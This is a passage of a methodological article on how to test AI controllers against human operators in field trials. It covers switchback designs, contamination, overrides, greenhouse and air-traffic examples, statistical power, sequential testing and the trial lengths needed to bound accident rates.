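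ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, and by 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years without problems related to the model. The companies' accounts differ on what happened after the shutdown. Yokogawa describes the same model as remaining usable after changes to the plant, while Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a new, more stable version that started in April 2022. If the plant switched versions, most of that record belongs to the second one. All these figures come from the companies. Yokogawa sells the system and sponsored the Control Global article.

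### Contamination between the two sides

During the 35 days, operators at Yokkaichi phoned a colleague several times to ask whether they could stop the AI, which was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Staff also told Yokogawa that people could gain new know-how by watching it. In a trial that also had days of human control, both reactions would cause contamination, meaning that one side of the comparison affects how the other performs. Operators who supervise the AI can step in when it makes bad decisions, and on their own days they can copy its good ones. A switchback at a single site is especially prone to contamination because the same people usually supervise the AI and run the plant on human days.

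When operators copy the AI during a trial, its advantage looks smaller. Suppose delay averages 8 minutes under the AI throughout a six-week trial. Under the operators, it averages 10 minutes for the first three weeks and 9 for the last three, after they have picked up part of the AI's method. The operators' average over the whole trial is then about 9.5 minutes, so the measured saving is about 1.5 minutes instead of 2. The gap also shrinks from 2 minutes in the first half to 1 in the second, which could look as if the AI were getting worse. Plotting each side separately would show that the operators had improved.

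This worry is realistic because people can often copy what an AI controller does. After the 2018 cucumber trial, *Remote Control of Greenhouse Vegetable Production with Artificial Intelligence* concluded that high profits depended on combining plenty of light, warmth and carbon dioxide at the right moments, and that growers could apply the lesson without AI. Copying can also start before the trial. The Yokkaichi operators had reviewed the AI's recommendations for six months, so they would no longer have represented operators who had never seen it work. The AI can also contaminate the comparison by learning from the operators, if it retrains on data from the human days.

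When operators copy the AI, the gap between them shrinks, so the trial underestimates how far the AI outperforms operators who have never seen it. The smaller gap may still be a fair estimate of what the company would lose by switching the AI off now. To prevent copying, the organizers could keep one crew away from the AI entirely and let another supervise it, but then any difference in skill between the crews becomes part of the result. With many sites, they can assign each site to the AI or to human operators and average out these differences over many crews.

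### Overrides and the effect of the AI alone

Rescues by human operators bias the result in the AI's favor. To measure this bias, analysts have to separate two effects. The effect of assigning the AI is the difference between all the AI days and all the human days, no matter who was in control at each moment. Medical statisticians call this an intention-to-treat comparison. The effect of the AI acting alone is the difference the trial would have found if nobody could step in.

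Suppose delay averages 10 minutes on human days in the 42-day trial. On 18 of the AI's 21 days, it averages 8 minutes. On each of the other three, the AI makes a serious mistake that would have raised the day's average to 30 minutes, but the operators take over in time to keep it to 10.

| Comparison | Average delay with the AI (minutes) | Difference from human days |
|---|---|---|
| All 21 AI days, with the overrides | 8.3 | 1.7 less |
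| Only the 18 AI days without an override | 8.0 | 2.0 less |
| The AI alone on all 21 days | 11.1 | 1.1 more |

The AI alone would have been worse than the operators, but the trial's results show it as better. The 11.1 minutes would not appear in the data, because the operators stepped in before the three bad days ran their course. Dropping the days with overrides to isolate the AI's own performance makes the bias worse, because those are the days on which the AI failed. The problem is more serious for accidents. If each of those mistakes could have caused a crash, the operators prevented all three, and the accident count on the AI days is zero.

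If operators will supervise the AI just as closely after the trial, the effect of assigning it is the right number for deciding whether to adopt it. Often they won't, because attention fades and companies tend to give each person more sites to watch. In the example, delay would average 9.2 minutes if the operators caught only two of the three mistakes, and 10.2 if they caught only one, which would eliminate the AI's advantage. When the AI only gives advice, as on the Chicago buses, the effect of assignment also reflects the times operators ignored its advice.

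Overrides can also hide good performance. If the nervous operators at Yokkaichi had stopped the AI whenever it surprised them, the records would have shown many interventions against a controller that was working well. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of failures. Organizers need a log of what the AI commanded, what the person did instead, when and why. Engineers can then replay each case in a simulator to estimate what the AI's command would have done, although the estimate is only as accurate as the simulator.

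### A lettuce trial that charged for interventions

The third Autonomous Greenhouse Challenge was about as long as the 42-day trial, and its organizers published detailed costs and a public dataset. *Lettuce Production in Intelligent Greenhouses* (Petropoulou, van Marrewijk and colleagues, 2023) describes how five teams' algorithms and a reference grew lettuce side by side in six similar compartments. After a practice round, the scored crop was planted on May 3, 2022, and harvested between June 9 and June 17. WUR's *succesfull first try out with autonomous lettuce growing*, which covers the practice round, says the organizers ran the reference. They were not commercial growers, and they had the advantage of knowing the scoring rules well.

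The algorithms chose the heating, lighting, ventilation and carbon dioxide levels, and decided when to space the plants out and when to harvest. The greenhouse staff set the irrigation and nutrients. To discourage rescues, the organizers charged a team €1 for each manual intervention in its algorithm. Adding the charges back changes the ranking:

| Compartment | Net profit as scored (€ per m²) | Without the intervention charge |
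|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.93 | 6.93 |
| Reference | 4.64 | 4.64 |
| DigitalCucumbers | 3.39 | 6.39 |
| VeggieMight | 2.14 | 3.14 |
| CVA | 1.47 | 3.47 |
| MondayLettuce | −0.47 | 1.53 |

The reference beat four of the five AI teams under the trial's scoring, which charges for interventions, but only three if that charge is removed. Neither result shows what an algorithm would have earned without interventions, because they may have changed how the crop grew. The charge discourages teams from intervening, but its size is arbitrary.

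Much of the difference in skill seems to lie in the decision of when to harvest. A head of lettuce earned the full price once it reached 250 grams, and extra weight did not raise the price. The reference harvested one day after its lettuce reached that weight, while the algorithms harvested five to nine days after. Petropoulou and colleagues could not calculate what the delay cost because they did not know the quality of the heads on the earlier dates. The reference also made mistakes, such as spacing its plants out too soon. Each had only one compartment, so the €1.29 gap between the winner and the reference could also reflect differences between compartments. Commercial growers plant and harvest continuously, so the profits do not carry over directly to their business.

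The fourth edition allowed no rescues. Maree and colleagues locked the teams out of their software from September 15, 2024, until harvest and blocked its outside connections. This is the cleanest way to measure how an algorithm performs alone. It is acceptable when the worst outcome is spoiled tomatoes, but on a highway or at a chemical plant, somebody has to be able to intervene.

### An examiner's standard in place of a human opponent

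An AI can also be tested against a fixed standard of competence, which avoids the problem of choosing a crew. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, from NATS, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, describes such a test, adapted from the assessment in a trainee controller course based on UK regulatory requirements. Developers can practice on about 30 exercises, but the three half-hour exam exercises stay hidden from them, as they do from trainees. An instructor watches each run, grades each competency on a four-level scale and writes down the reasons. A certified assessor then reads the reports and rates each competency as satisfactory or unsatisfactory, and the AI passes only if every rating is satisfactory.

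The researchers tested two prototypes. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon uses an optimization algorithm to search for efficient flight paths. Neither uses machine learning, though the same test could assess a system that does. In January 2025, Falcon was satisfactory only in coordination, which covers agreements with neighboring sectors, and Hawk was not satisfactory in any category. In August, after revisions, Hawk was satisfactory in coordination, planning and controlling, but still not in safety.

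Hawk failed on safety even though aircraft under its control always stayed at least 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet apart. The assessor recorded one unsafe instruction and six failures to *ensure* separation. Trainees learn to give instructions that would keep aircraft apart even if no further instruction followed. If two paths cross, for example, a controller can clear the climbing aircraft only to a level 1,000 feet below the other. Letting it climb further and planning to turn it later may work just as well, but fails if the pilot responds late or the wind shifts. A count of collisions or lost separations would have given Hawk a perfect score, but the assessor could see how much it had relied on events going as planned.

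Examiners can judge the same run differently. At least seven instructors independently graded each of 19 runs, some by trainees and some by the software. The average correlation between instructors' rankings was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. That is far better than chance, but the remaining disagreement is a good reason to have an assessor weigh several reports. The instructors were about as consistent on the software as on the trainees, though they may still favor familiar methods. Falcon's highly optimized paths fitted the taught techniques less well than Hawk's, which helps explain why Hawk scored higher for controlling. An examiner who marks down an unusual solution might be penalizing a good one, or might be right that colleagues need to be able to predict what a controller will do.

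A pass would put an AI level with a beginning trainee, not a working controller, and the simulator leaves out much of the job. The agents send instructions through software, so no pilot mishears them, and the test does not assess communication or human factors. Agreements with neighboring sectors are largely fixed in advance, developers can turn the wind off, and aircraft without a working transponder are out of scope. The researchers checked the flight paths against the training college's simulator, not real flights. In each of the three exam exercises, at least 92% of aircraft stayed within the tolerances instructors suggested.

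## What six weeks can show about routine performance

Routine performance covers the outcomes a site produces every day, such as average delay or energy use. The 42-day trial compares 21 daily averages of delay under the AI with 21 under the human operators. Whether that is enough depends on how much delay varies from day to day under a single controller. The standard deviation (SD) measures this variation and is roughly the typical distance between one day's figure and the average.

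Suppose the days are independent, meaning that one bad day does not make the next more likely to be bad. The smallest effect the trial can detect with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, is then

$$(1.96 + 0.84)\times SD\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{21}+\frac{1}{21}} \;=\; 2.8\times SD\times\sqrt{\frac{2}{21}} \;\approx\; 0.86\times SD$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. If delay averages 10 minutes with an SD of 2 minutes, the trial can reliably detect a change of about 1.7 minutes, or 17%. If the AI's true saving is half that, only about 29% of such trials will detect it. Those that do will overestimate it by at least 40%, because a smaller estimate would not be statistically significant.

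| Day-to-day SD (% of average) | Smallest detectable effect | If weather and demand explain 75% of the variance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 8.6% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 17% | 8.6% |
| 30% | 26% | 13% |

The AI in the DeepMind and Trane cooling trials used 9% and 13% less energy than the programmed rules. A six-week trial could reliably detect a 9% saving only if the standard deviation were about 10% or less. Trials for smaller effects soon become impractically long, because detecting an effect half the size takes four times as many days. With a standard deviation of 20%, detecting a 5% change would take about 500 days.

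### Adjusting for weather and demand

The last column of the table shows why analysts rarely compare raw averages. Much of the variation in energy use comes from the weather, and much of the variation in delay comes from traffic volume. An analyst can estimate the effect of these factors, subtract it, and compare what remains. If the factors explain 75% of the variance (the square of the SD), the remaining SD is half the original, and the smallest detectable effect is also halved.

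Adjustment can shorten a trial considerably. In simulated switchbacks, *Design-Aware Variance Reduction for Switchback Experiments* (2026) found that an unadjusted comparison needed about two weeks to reach 80% power. One adjustment based on predictions of the outcome needed about one week, and a more elaborate one needed about three days. But those simulations had many regions and hourly data. With 42 daily figures from one site, an analyst can safely adjust for perhaps two or three factors. The analyst should choose factors that the controller cannot influence and name them before the trial, to avoid trying several adjustments and keeping the most flattering.

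The schedule can account for regular cycles. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* shows that balancing these cycles between the two controllers reduces the variance of the estimate, so each controller in the 42-day trial gets three Mondays, three Tuesdays, and so on.

### Correlated days and weekly switching

Days are seldom independent. A heat wave lasts for several days, and roadworks can raise delay for two weeks. Choosing the controller at random each day reduces the harm this does, because a run of bad days will probably be split between the AI and the human operators. Pankratev (2026), in *Powerful Switchback Experiments*, shows that making a new random assignment in every period cancels the effect of such correlation on average.

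With weekly switching, the whole heat wave can fall to one controller. Liu and Zhong give a formula for the variance of an average over *n* consecutive days when neighboring days have a correlation of *ρ* that fades with distance:

$$\frac{SD^2}{n}\left[1+2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\left(1-\frac{k}{n}\right)\rho^k\right]$$

If *ρ* is 0.5, a week of data gives about as much information as three independent days. The smallest detectable effect in the 42-day trial then rises from 0.86 to about 1.35 SDs, or from 17% to 27% in the delay example. Even these larger figures are optimistic, because three weeks on each side are too few to estimate the variation well.

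Weekly switching also limits how low the p-value can be, however much the AI reduces delay. If the AI gets three of the six weeks, there are only 20 ways to choose them. A permutation test assumes that the AI makes no difference, so each week would have had the same delay whoever was in charge. The analyst calculates the difference in delay between AI weeks and human weeks under all 20 schedules. The p-value is the share of schedules that give a difference at least as large as the real one. Because the real schedule is one of the 20, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/20, or 0.05.

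Suppose the three AI weeks had the three lowest delays. Of the 20 possible schedules, this one favors the AI most, and the reverse schedule favors the operators by the same amount. A two-sided test counts both, so the p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, and it would be the same even if the AI had eliminated delay.

Tossing a coin for each week would allow 64 schedules and a two-sided p-value as low as 0.03, but one trial in 32 would give all six weeks to the same controller. A t-test on the six weekly averages can also produce a p-value below 0.05, but it assumes that weekly averages follow a bell curve, which six numbers cannot confirm. Switching daily is better if carryover is short enough. If the AI and the operators each get three of every day of the week, there are 1.28 billion possible schedules, so the number of schedules no longer limits the p-value. Strict daily alternation has only two possible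 schedules, one starting with the AI and one with the operators. Trials that use it, including the cooling trials, therefore have to rely on assumptions about how days vary.

### Why millions of decisions are not millions of observations

A highway system that updates 50 signs every 30 seconds makes about three million decisions in 21 days, but the effective sample is much smaller because these decisions are not independent. All the decisions on one day share the same weather, crew and incidents, such as a broken-down truck in the left lane. They also affect each other, since the speed limit at 8:00 changes the traffic at 8:01.

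Pankratev separates the variation in a switchback into individual noise, which shrinks as the number of observations in each period grows, and shocks shared by everyone in the period, which do not. Suppose 10,000 vehicles use the highway each day, individual delays have an SD of 10 minutes, and the shocks shared by all vehicles on a given day have an SD of 2 minutes. Averaging over the 10,000 vehicles reduces the SD from individual noise to 0.1 minutes, but the SD from shared shocks remains 2 minutes.

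An analyst who treated all 420,000 vehicles as independent would calculate a standard error (the typical error in the estimated difference between controllers) of 0.03 minutes. The correct figure is 0.62 minutes, about 20 times larger. With the smaller figure, a difference of 0.3 minutes would look like overwhelming evidence that the controllers differ, even though chance alone would often produce a difference that large.

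Shared shocks can greatly increase the data a trial needs, even when they account for a small part of the variance. In one of Pankratev's examples, they make up 20% of the variance on a platform whose regions differ greatly in size. A switchback there needs 14 times as much data as a test that assigned individuals independently, if such a test were free of interference. Adding days or sites would help, as would predicting the shared shocks, but taking more readings on the same days would make little difference. Data on rainfall, which can help predict those shocks, may therefore be more useful than data on each vehicle.

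### Looking at the results early

If managers check the p-value every week during a six-week trial and stop as soon as it falls below 0.05, they have six chances of getting a false positive. If the AI makes no difference, the probability of wrongly concluding that it does rises from 5% to about 15%. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) calls this repeated checking "peeking". *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) simulated a survey with no true effect and checked the results 241 times as respondents came in. The false positive rate rose far above 5% with ordinary p-values but stayed below 5% with a method designed for repeated checks.

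Such methods produce what *Always Valid Inference* (Johari, Pekelis and Walsh, 2015) calls always-valid p-values, which remain reliable no matter when the user stops. *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) explains one way to build them. Each day, the analyst calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the data fit a real effect than no effect. If there is no effect, this ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20. The analyst can therefore stop whenever the ratio reaches 20 and keep the false-positive rate at 5%. The always-valid p-value is 1 divided by the ratio.

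This freedom requires wider confidence intervals. In a common version, the always-valid interval at the end of the 42 days is at least 50% wider than an ordinary one. If the ratio has not reached 20 by then, the trial is inconclusive. Many versions are also only approximately valid with little data. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (2023), which deals with medical trials on a single patient, warns that the intervals may be unreliable early on. A trial at one site has the same problem, so it makes sense to wait a couple of weeks before the first look. Correlated days and carryover are less of an obstacle, because *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) handles both by basing the calculation on the random assignment instead of a model of how outcomes change over time.

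For a six-week trial, a single planned interim look may be the better choice. The organizers could check the results after three weeks, stop early only if the p-value is below 0.005, and otherwise require a p-value below about 0.048 at the end. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5% and loses almost no power.

A trial that stops early, after two good weeks, also tests the controller under only two weeks of conditions. The Center for the Built Environment's *Novel M&V* (2024) describes a switchback trial in a Chicago building that combined sequential testing with several stopping criteria, all fixed in advance. The analysts reported the savings only once the data had met every criterion. One useful criterion would be a minimum range of weather or traffic.

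### A home-heating comparison whose ranking changed

A trial can run for enough days and still mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, tested two controllers in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana with a heat pump and electric backup heating. One used model predictive control (MPC). Every hour, it planned the next 24 hours of heating with a model of the house and carried out the first hour of the plan. Engineers had fitted that model largely by hand. The other controller used reinforcement learning (RL) to fit a similar model automatically and adjust it every midnight. The trial compared both with the existing thermostat, whose settings the occupants chose.

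The RL controller ran in early 2025 and the MPC controller in early 2023, and each trial produced 23 usable days of data. The thermostat data covered 65 usable days from the winter of 2022–23. To allow for the weather, the researchers fitted a curve of daily electricity use against outdoor temperature for each controller, then compared the curves between −7 and 5 °C. Over that range, RL used 22% less electricity than the thermostat, and MPC used 20% less.

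But the three had not kept the house equally warm. The occupants had held the thermostat at 21 °C, while the new controllers targeted 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night. On a cold day, RL let the daytime setting fall to 19 °C. Because a cooler house needs less electricity for heating, the researchers also compared electricity use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. On that basis, MPC saved 12.7% and RL 7.3%, so both savings shrank and the ranking reversed.

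Neither ranking is secure. The 95% interval for RL's saving ran from 14% to 30% before the correction and from −1% to about 15% after it, so the corrected data are consistent with no saving. These intervals cover only the scatter of days around the fitted curves, not changes in the house or the occupants' habits between the two winters. A switchback within one winter would have largely avoided those changes.

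The controllers' settings also accounted for part of the difference in comfort. The MPC system retuned its penalty for discomfort every 12 hours to keep the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%, while the RL system's penalty was fixed. With a higher penalty, the RL system might have kept occupants warmer but used more energy. Organizers can avoid much of this ambiguity by choosing which outcome to compare before the trial, such as energy use at a stated level of comfort.

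Faults in outside software and measuring equipment interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in all, and the researchers excluded the affected days. That is reasonable for comparing the two methods when they work, but a household deciding whether to install the system would want those days included.

### Other seasons and rare conditions

Even a sound comparison applies only to the conditions it was run in. When the Indiana team later reused the MPC approach for summer cooling, with the existing model-fitting code and no manual tuning, the model was not accurate enough to deliver similar savings. A statistical adjustment for temperature can correct for a somewhat mild March, but extending that adjustment to July would be guesswork.

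*Demonstrating the reliability of randomized measurement and verification for switchable control retrofits* examined how long it takes to estimate the savings from a change in building controls. The study used two years of hourly data from 639 commercial buildings and calculated the effect of a hypothetical change in chilled-water temperature. Switching at random between the old and new settings typically took 36 weeks to estimate the savings, six times the length of a six-week trial. A conventional before-and-after comparison took 104 weeks and was usually less accurate.

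If the organizers have only 42 days, they can spread them over the year, with two weeks each in winter, spring and summer. They can also keep a small comparison going after adoption, which the study of 639 buildings also examined. If human operators run the site on one randomly chosen day in ten for a year, that gives about 36 human days across all seasons. For the same day-to-day SD, the smallest detectable effect would be about 0.49 SDs, much smaller than in the original trial, though analysts would have to adjust for the larger swings in weather.

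Rare conditions are harder to observe. If a certain kind of storm occurs on 1% of days at random, there is a 66% chance that the 42-day trial contains none, and an 81% chance that the AI never runs the site during one. If the storms come only in winter, a spring trial will miss them. A single storm day would provide little evidence about average performance in storms. Engineers can test such conditions in a simulator or stage some of them, for example by disconnecting a sensor under supervision. Until there is better evidence, they can return control to the operators when conditions leave the tested range.

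### Novelty and software updates

The effect of an AI controller can change during the trial. Staff may watch a new system closely for the first fortnight and then lose interest, or they may distrust it at first and cooperate later. Users may also need time to adjust. The simplest remedy is to run the AI for a few weeks before the measured trial begins. Analysts should also plot the difference in performance between AI days and human days for each week.

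Such a plot can reveal only a large change. Each half of the trial has half the days, and comparing the halves combines the errors of both. The smallest detectable change between the first three weeks and the last three is therefore twice the smallest effect the full trial can detect, or about 1.7 SDs. In the delay example, the AI's advantage would have to change by about 3.5 minutes to be detected. Finding no significant change is thus weak evidence that there was no novelty effect.

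Software updates cause the same difficulty. The RL controller in Indiana changed every night, so its 22% is an average over many versions. The early versions kept the house colder while they were still learning. The automatic updates also drove one part of the model to an impossible value, which implied that sunshine cooled the house. If the trial is meant to evaluate a particular version, engineers should freeze it on the first day. If continual learning is part of the product, the trial can evaluate the whole updating process, but only if engineers log every version and keep the process unchanged. If an urgent repair is unavoidable, analysts should report the periods before and after it separately, with their wider intervals.

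A result can also go out of date when the plant changes. Lademann and colleagues point out that industrial energy systems change continually, as equipment wears, new components arrive and pricing models change, and that the AI may need retraining each time. A retrained controller needs at least a short new comparison.

### Choice of site

Organizers tend to choose sites with cooperative managers, good sensors and obvious room for improvement. That room for improvement can inflate the result. *Why has advanced commercial HVAC control not yet achieved its promise?* (2024) notes that many buildings could save a good deal of energy if someone repaired stuck dampers and replaced clogged filters. If engineers make these repairs while installing the AI, a before-and-after comparison will include the savings from the repairs in the AI's result. A switchback avoids that error, since both controllers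 use the repaired equipment, but it can still overstate the AI's advantage if the old controller is badly tuned. Engineers should therefore repair the equipment before the trial and tune the existing controls, as Trane did.

Trials in part of a building are also affected by heat from neighboring rooms. Khabbazi and Kircher propose correcting for this with temperature readings from the adjacent zones. The reported savings fit this concern. *Field demonstration of predictive heating control for an all-electric house* (2024) reviewed 12 field studies of home heating, only five of which had lasted more than two weeks. Among studies that measured both the new and the old controller, average savings were 15% when the new one ran the whole building and 36% when it ran only part. With so few studies, other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

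A trial at a single site also can't show how much the effect varies between sites. DiDi's dispatch algorithm raised driver income in some cities and lowered it in another, so a trial in one city could have misled the company about the rest. Organizers can address this by listing the sites where the AI might eventually run and choosing several at random. If they can use only one, they should at least choose a typical site.

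### What a well-run trial establishes

Suppose the organizers assign days at random, freeze the software, choose average delay as the main outcome in advance and run the full 42 days. Suppose also that carryover is negligible and the operators' performance stays steady. Delay averages 10 minutes under the operators and 8.1 under the AI, with a 95% interval for the saving of 0.7 to 3.1 minutes. This is good evidence that putting this version of the AI in charge, with this crew supervising it, reduced delay at this site during those six weeks. The size of the reduction is less certain, because the interval runs from 7% to 31%. If the AI must cut delay by at least 15% to justify its price, the trial doesn't show whether it is worth buying.

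A smaller difference can be informative too. Suppose the AI saves 0.3 minutes of delay, with an interval from 0.9 minutes lost to 1.5 saved. If the organizers had decided beforehand that up to one extra minute of delay was acceptable, the trial has shown that the AI is non-inferior on delay, though not that it is better. That may be enough for an agency that wants the AI mainly to free its staff for other work.

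## Why an accident-free six weeks proves little

The 42-day trial produces a figure for delay every day, but accidents are too rare to measure that way. Suppose the site has one accident a year under its human operators. The most likely result of the trial is then no accidents under either the AI or the operators. This would be weak evidence that the AI is safe, because an AI several times more dangerous than the operators would usually produce the same result.

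### The upper limit after zero accidents

Assume that accidents happen independently of each other, at a steady average rate of *r* per day. The chance of getting through *n* days without one is then e<sup>−rn</sup>. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which an accident-free run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

$$e^{-rn}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad r=\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

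If all 42 days pass without an accident, the limit for the whole site is 3/42, or one accident every 14 days. But the AI controls the site for only 21 of those days, so its own limit is 3/21, or one accident every 7 days. A trial with no accidents therefore rules out only AI accident rates above about 52 a year, at a site where the operators have one a year.

| AI's true accident rate | Chance of no accident in its 21 days |
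|---|---|
| 1 a year (same as the operators) | 94% |
| 2 a year | 89% |
| 5 a year | 75% |
| 10 a year | 56% |
| 52 a year | 5% |

An AI ten times as dangerous as the operators would still get through the trial without an accident more often than not.

To show that the AI has less than one accident a year, the site would need about three accident-free years with the AI in charge every day, or six if it alternated with the operators. Even a good controller that averages one accident every ten years has a 26% chance of failing this test by having at least one accident in three years. If the organizers allow one accident, the same controller fails only 8% of the time, but the test has to last 4.7 years instead of three to support the same claim.

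Testers have to choose between these tests in advance. Suppose they plan for three accident-free years, have an accident, and then extend the trial to 4.7 years with one accident allowed. The chance of passing an AI that really averages one accident a year rises from 5% to nearly 8%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns against such extensions in road tests of automated vehicles. ISO 21448, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the same zero-accident formula to decide how far a vehicle must drive. The paper adds that the formula is valid only if the test routes cover the hazardous situations the vehicle will meet in service, so three accident-free years on dry roads would be weak evidence of safety on ice.

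### Pooling ten sites

A company can collect AI days faster by running the trial at several sites at once. Ten sites with 21 AI days each provide 210 site-days. If no site has an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate falls to one every 70 days per site, or about five a year. Lowering the limit to one a year would take about 52 sites for six weeks, or ten sites running the AI every day for about three and a half months.

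The pooled limit applies to the average accident rate across the ten sites. Suppose the AI is perfectly safe at nine of them and has an accident every two weeks on average at the tenth, where a sensor is badly placed. The average is then one accident every 140 days per site, well within the limit, and there is a 22% chance that all ten sites finish the trial without an accident. For the tenth site alone, the limit is still one accident every 7 days, so the results from the other nine should do little to reassure its manager.

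Pooling also assumes that every site runs the same software and that accidents at different sites are independent. A faulty message from a shared server could cause problems at every site on the same day. For such faults, ten sites that use the AI on the same days provide no more exposure than one. The sites may also all have mild spring weather during the trial. Spreading the site-days over different seasons and climates would make the pooled figure more convincing, though the formula would give the same number.

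### Comparing two accident counts

Showing that the AI is safer than the operators requires accident counts for both, and the zero-accident limit covers only the AI. If the two have equal exposure and equal true accident rates, each accident is as likely to fall on an AI day as on a human day, so the chance that five accidents would all fall on human days is 1/32, or about 3%. Five to none is the smallest difference that would show the AI to be safer at the one-sided 5% level, and a site that averages one accident a year will almost never have five in six weeks.

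Likewise, if the trial's only accident falls on an AI day, this is almost no evidence that the AI is more dangerous, since the accident had an even chance of falling on one. Investigators may still learn a great deal from how it happened.

With larger counts, analysts can calculate a confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates. If the AI has *x<sub>A</sub>* accidents in exposure *n<sub>A</sub>* and the humans have *x<sub>H</sub>* in exposure *n<sub>H</sub>*, the 95% interval is approximately

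$$\frac{x_A/n_A}{x_H/n_H}\times\exp\left(\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_A}+\frac{1}{x_H}}\right)$$

Suppose a longer trial with equal exposure records 8 accidents under the AI and 12 under the operators. The AI has a third fewer accidents, but the interval for the ratio runs from 0.27 to 1.63, so the data are consistent with anything from 73% fewer accidents under the AI to 63% more. At one accident a year per site, even these 20 accidents would take about 20 site-years to collect.

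The width of the interval depends only on the two accident counts, and mostly on the smaller one. If the operators' record goes back decades and contains thousands of accidents, their count adds almost nothing to the width. Using such a record saves time, but traffic, equipment and the definition of an accident may all have changed over those decades.

### Ruling out a 20% increase

Many organizations would adopt an AI controller that saves money or delay as long as it doesn't cause more accidents. They then need a non-inferiority test with a stated margin. Suppose they would accept anything up to a 20% increase in accidents, and suppose the true rates are in fact equal. They want an 80% chance of ruling out a larger increase in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If each side has *x* accidents, the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √(2/*x*), and the number they need is

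$$x=\frac{2\,(1.645+0.842)^2}{(\ln 1.2)^2}\approx 370$$

If a site averages one accident a year, that means 370 site-years under the AI and another 370 under the operators. A 42-day trial provides 21 site-days under each, so collecting that much data would take about 6,400 such trials.

| Largest acceptable increase | Accidents needed on each side | 42-day trials at one accident a year |
|---|---|---|
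| 10% | 1,360 | 23,600 |
| 20% | 370 | 6,400 |
| 50% | 75 | 1,300 |
| 100% | 26 | 450 |

Even ruling out a doubling of the accident rate would take hundreds of trials. Less data is needed if the AI is truly safer, because its accident rate is then further below the increase being ruled out. If the AI has 20% fewer accidents than the operators, about 85 accidents on the human side and 68 on the AI side are enough to rule out a 20% increase. But the organizers can't count on this when they plan the trial, because they are running it to find out whether the AI is safer.

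A trial needs less time to test safety where accidents are more frequent, such as on a long stretch of busy highway that may have a crash every few days. A trial can also count frequent events such as hard braking instead of accidents, if those events predict accidents well.

### The RAND estimate for driverless cars

Deaths on American roads are the best-known example of this problem. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, examined how far driverless cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which driverless cars would have to drive without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 rate. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at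 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

This is the easiest case, because it assumes that no one dies during the test. Cars exactly as safe as the average human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so they would pass only 5% of the time. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive to show that they are safer than human drivers. If the cars really had 20% fewer deaths, they would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. If they had 5% fewer, they would need to drive 215 billion miles.

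These figures hold only if the human death rate is known exactly and doesn't change. But it fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, so a car that matched human drivers at the start of a long test might be worse than them by the end. Injuries and crashes are much more practical to test. There were 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, would support the corresponding claims.

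Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish safety before driverless cars go on sale. The underlying argument had appeared in aerospace more than 20 years earlier, in work by Butler and Finelli and by Littlewood and Strigini. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, complains that Kalra and Paddock's report mentions neither.

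### Starting from a prior belief

Strigini also co-wrote a reply to the RAND report, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020). It points out that engineers usually know something about a system before they test it on the road. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible accident rate, and updates it with the test results to give the probability that the rate is below some limit. The RAND calculation instead gives the probability that a car worse than the limit would pass the test.

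A full prior requires a probability for every possible accident rate, and nobody can justify that much detail. When the data contain few or no accidents, an arbitrary choice of prior can determine the result. The conservative Bayesian method of Zhao and colleagues requires only a partial belief, such as "we are 90% sure that the car meets its design goal". It then uses whichever prior consistent with that belief gives the least favorable answer.

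In their main example, the design goal is a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and the engineers are 90% sure that the car meets it. The least favorable prior puts this 90% exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where accident-free driving takes longest to expose the problem. The odds that the car is at least as safe as a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1. To be 95% sure, the engineers need odds of 19 to 1. Every mile without a death improves the odds slightly, and the distance required is

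$$n=\frac{\ln(19/9)}{1.09\times10^{-8}-1.09\times10^{-10}}\approx 69\text{ million miles}$$

This is a quarter of the RAND figure, mainly because the engineers are already 90% sure that the car meets its goal, and the driving only has to raise their confidence to 95%. If they start out only 10% sure, the same method requires 476 million miles, well above the RAND figure.

By the same formulas, one death during testing raises the method's requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, while the ordinary bound rises from 275 million to about 435 million. The method's requirement rises more because the engineers' belief allows the car to be far better than its goal, with almost no deaths at all, and a death is a strong sign that this belief was wrong.

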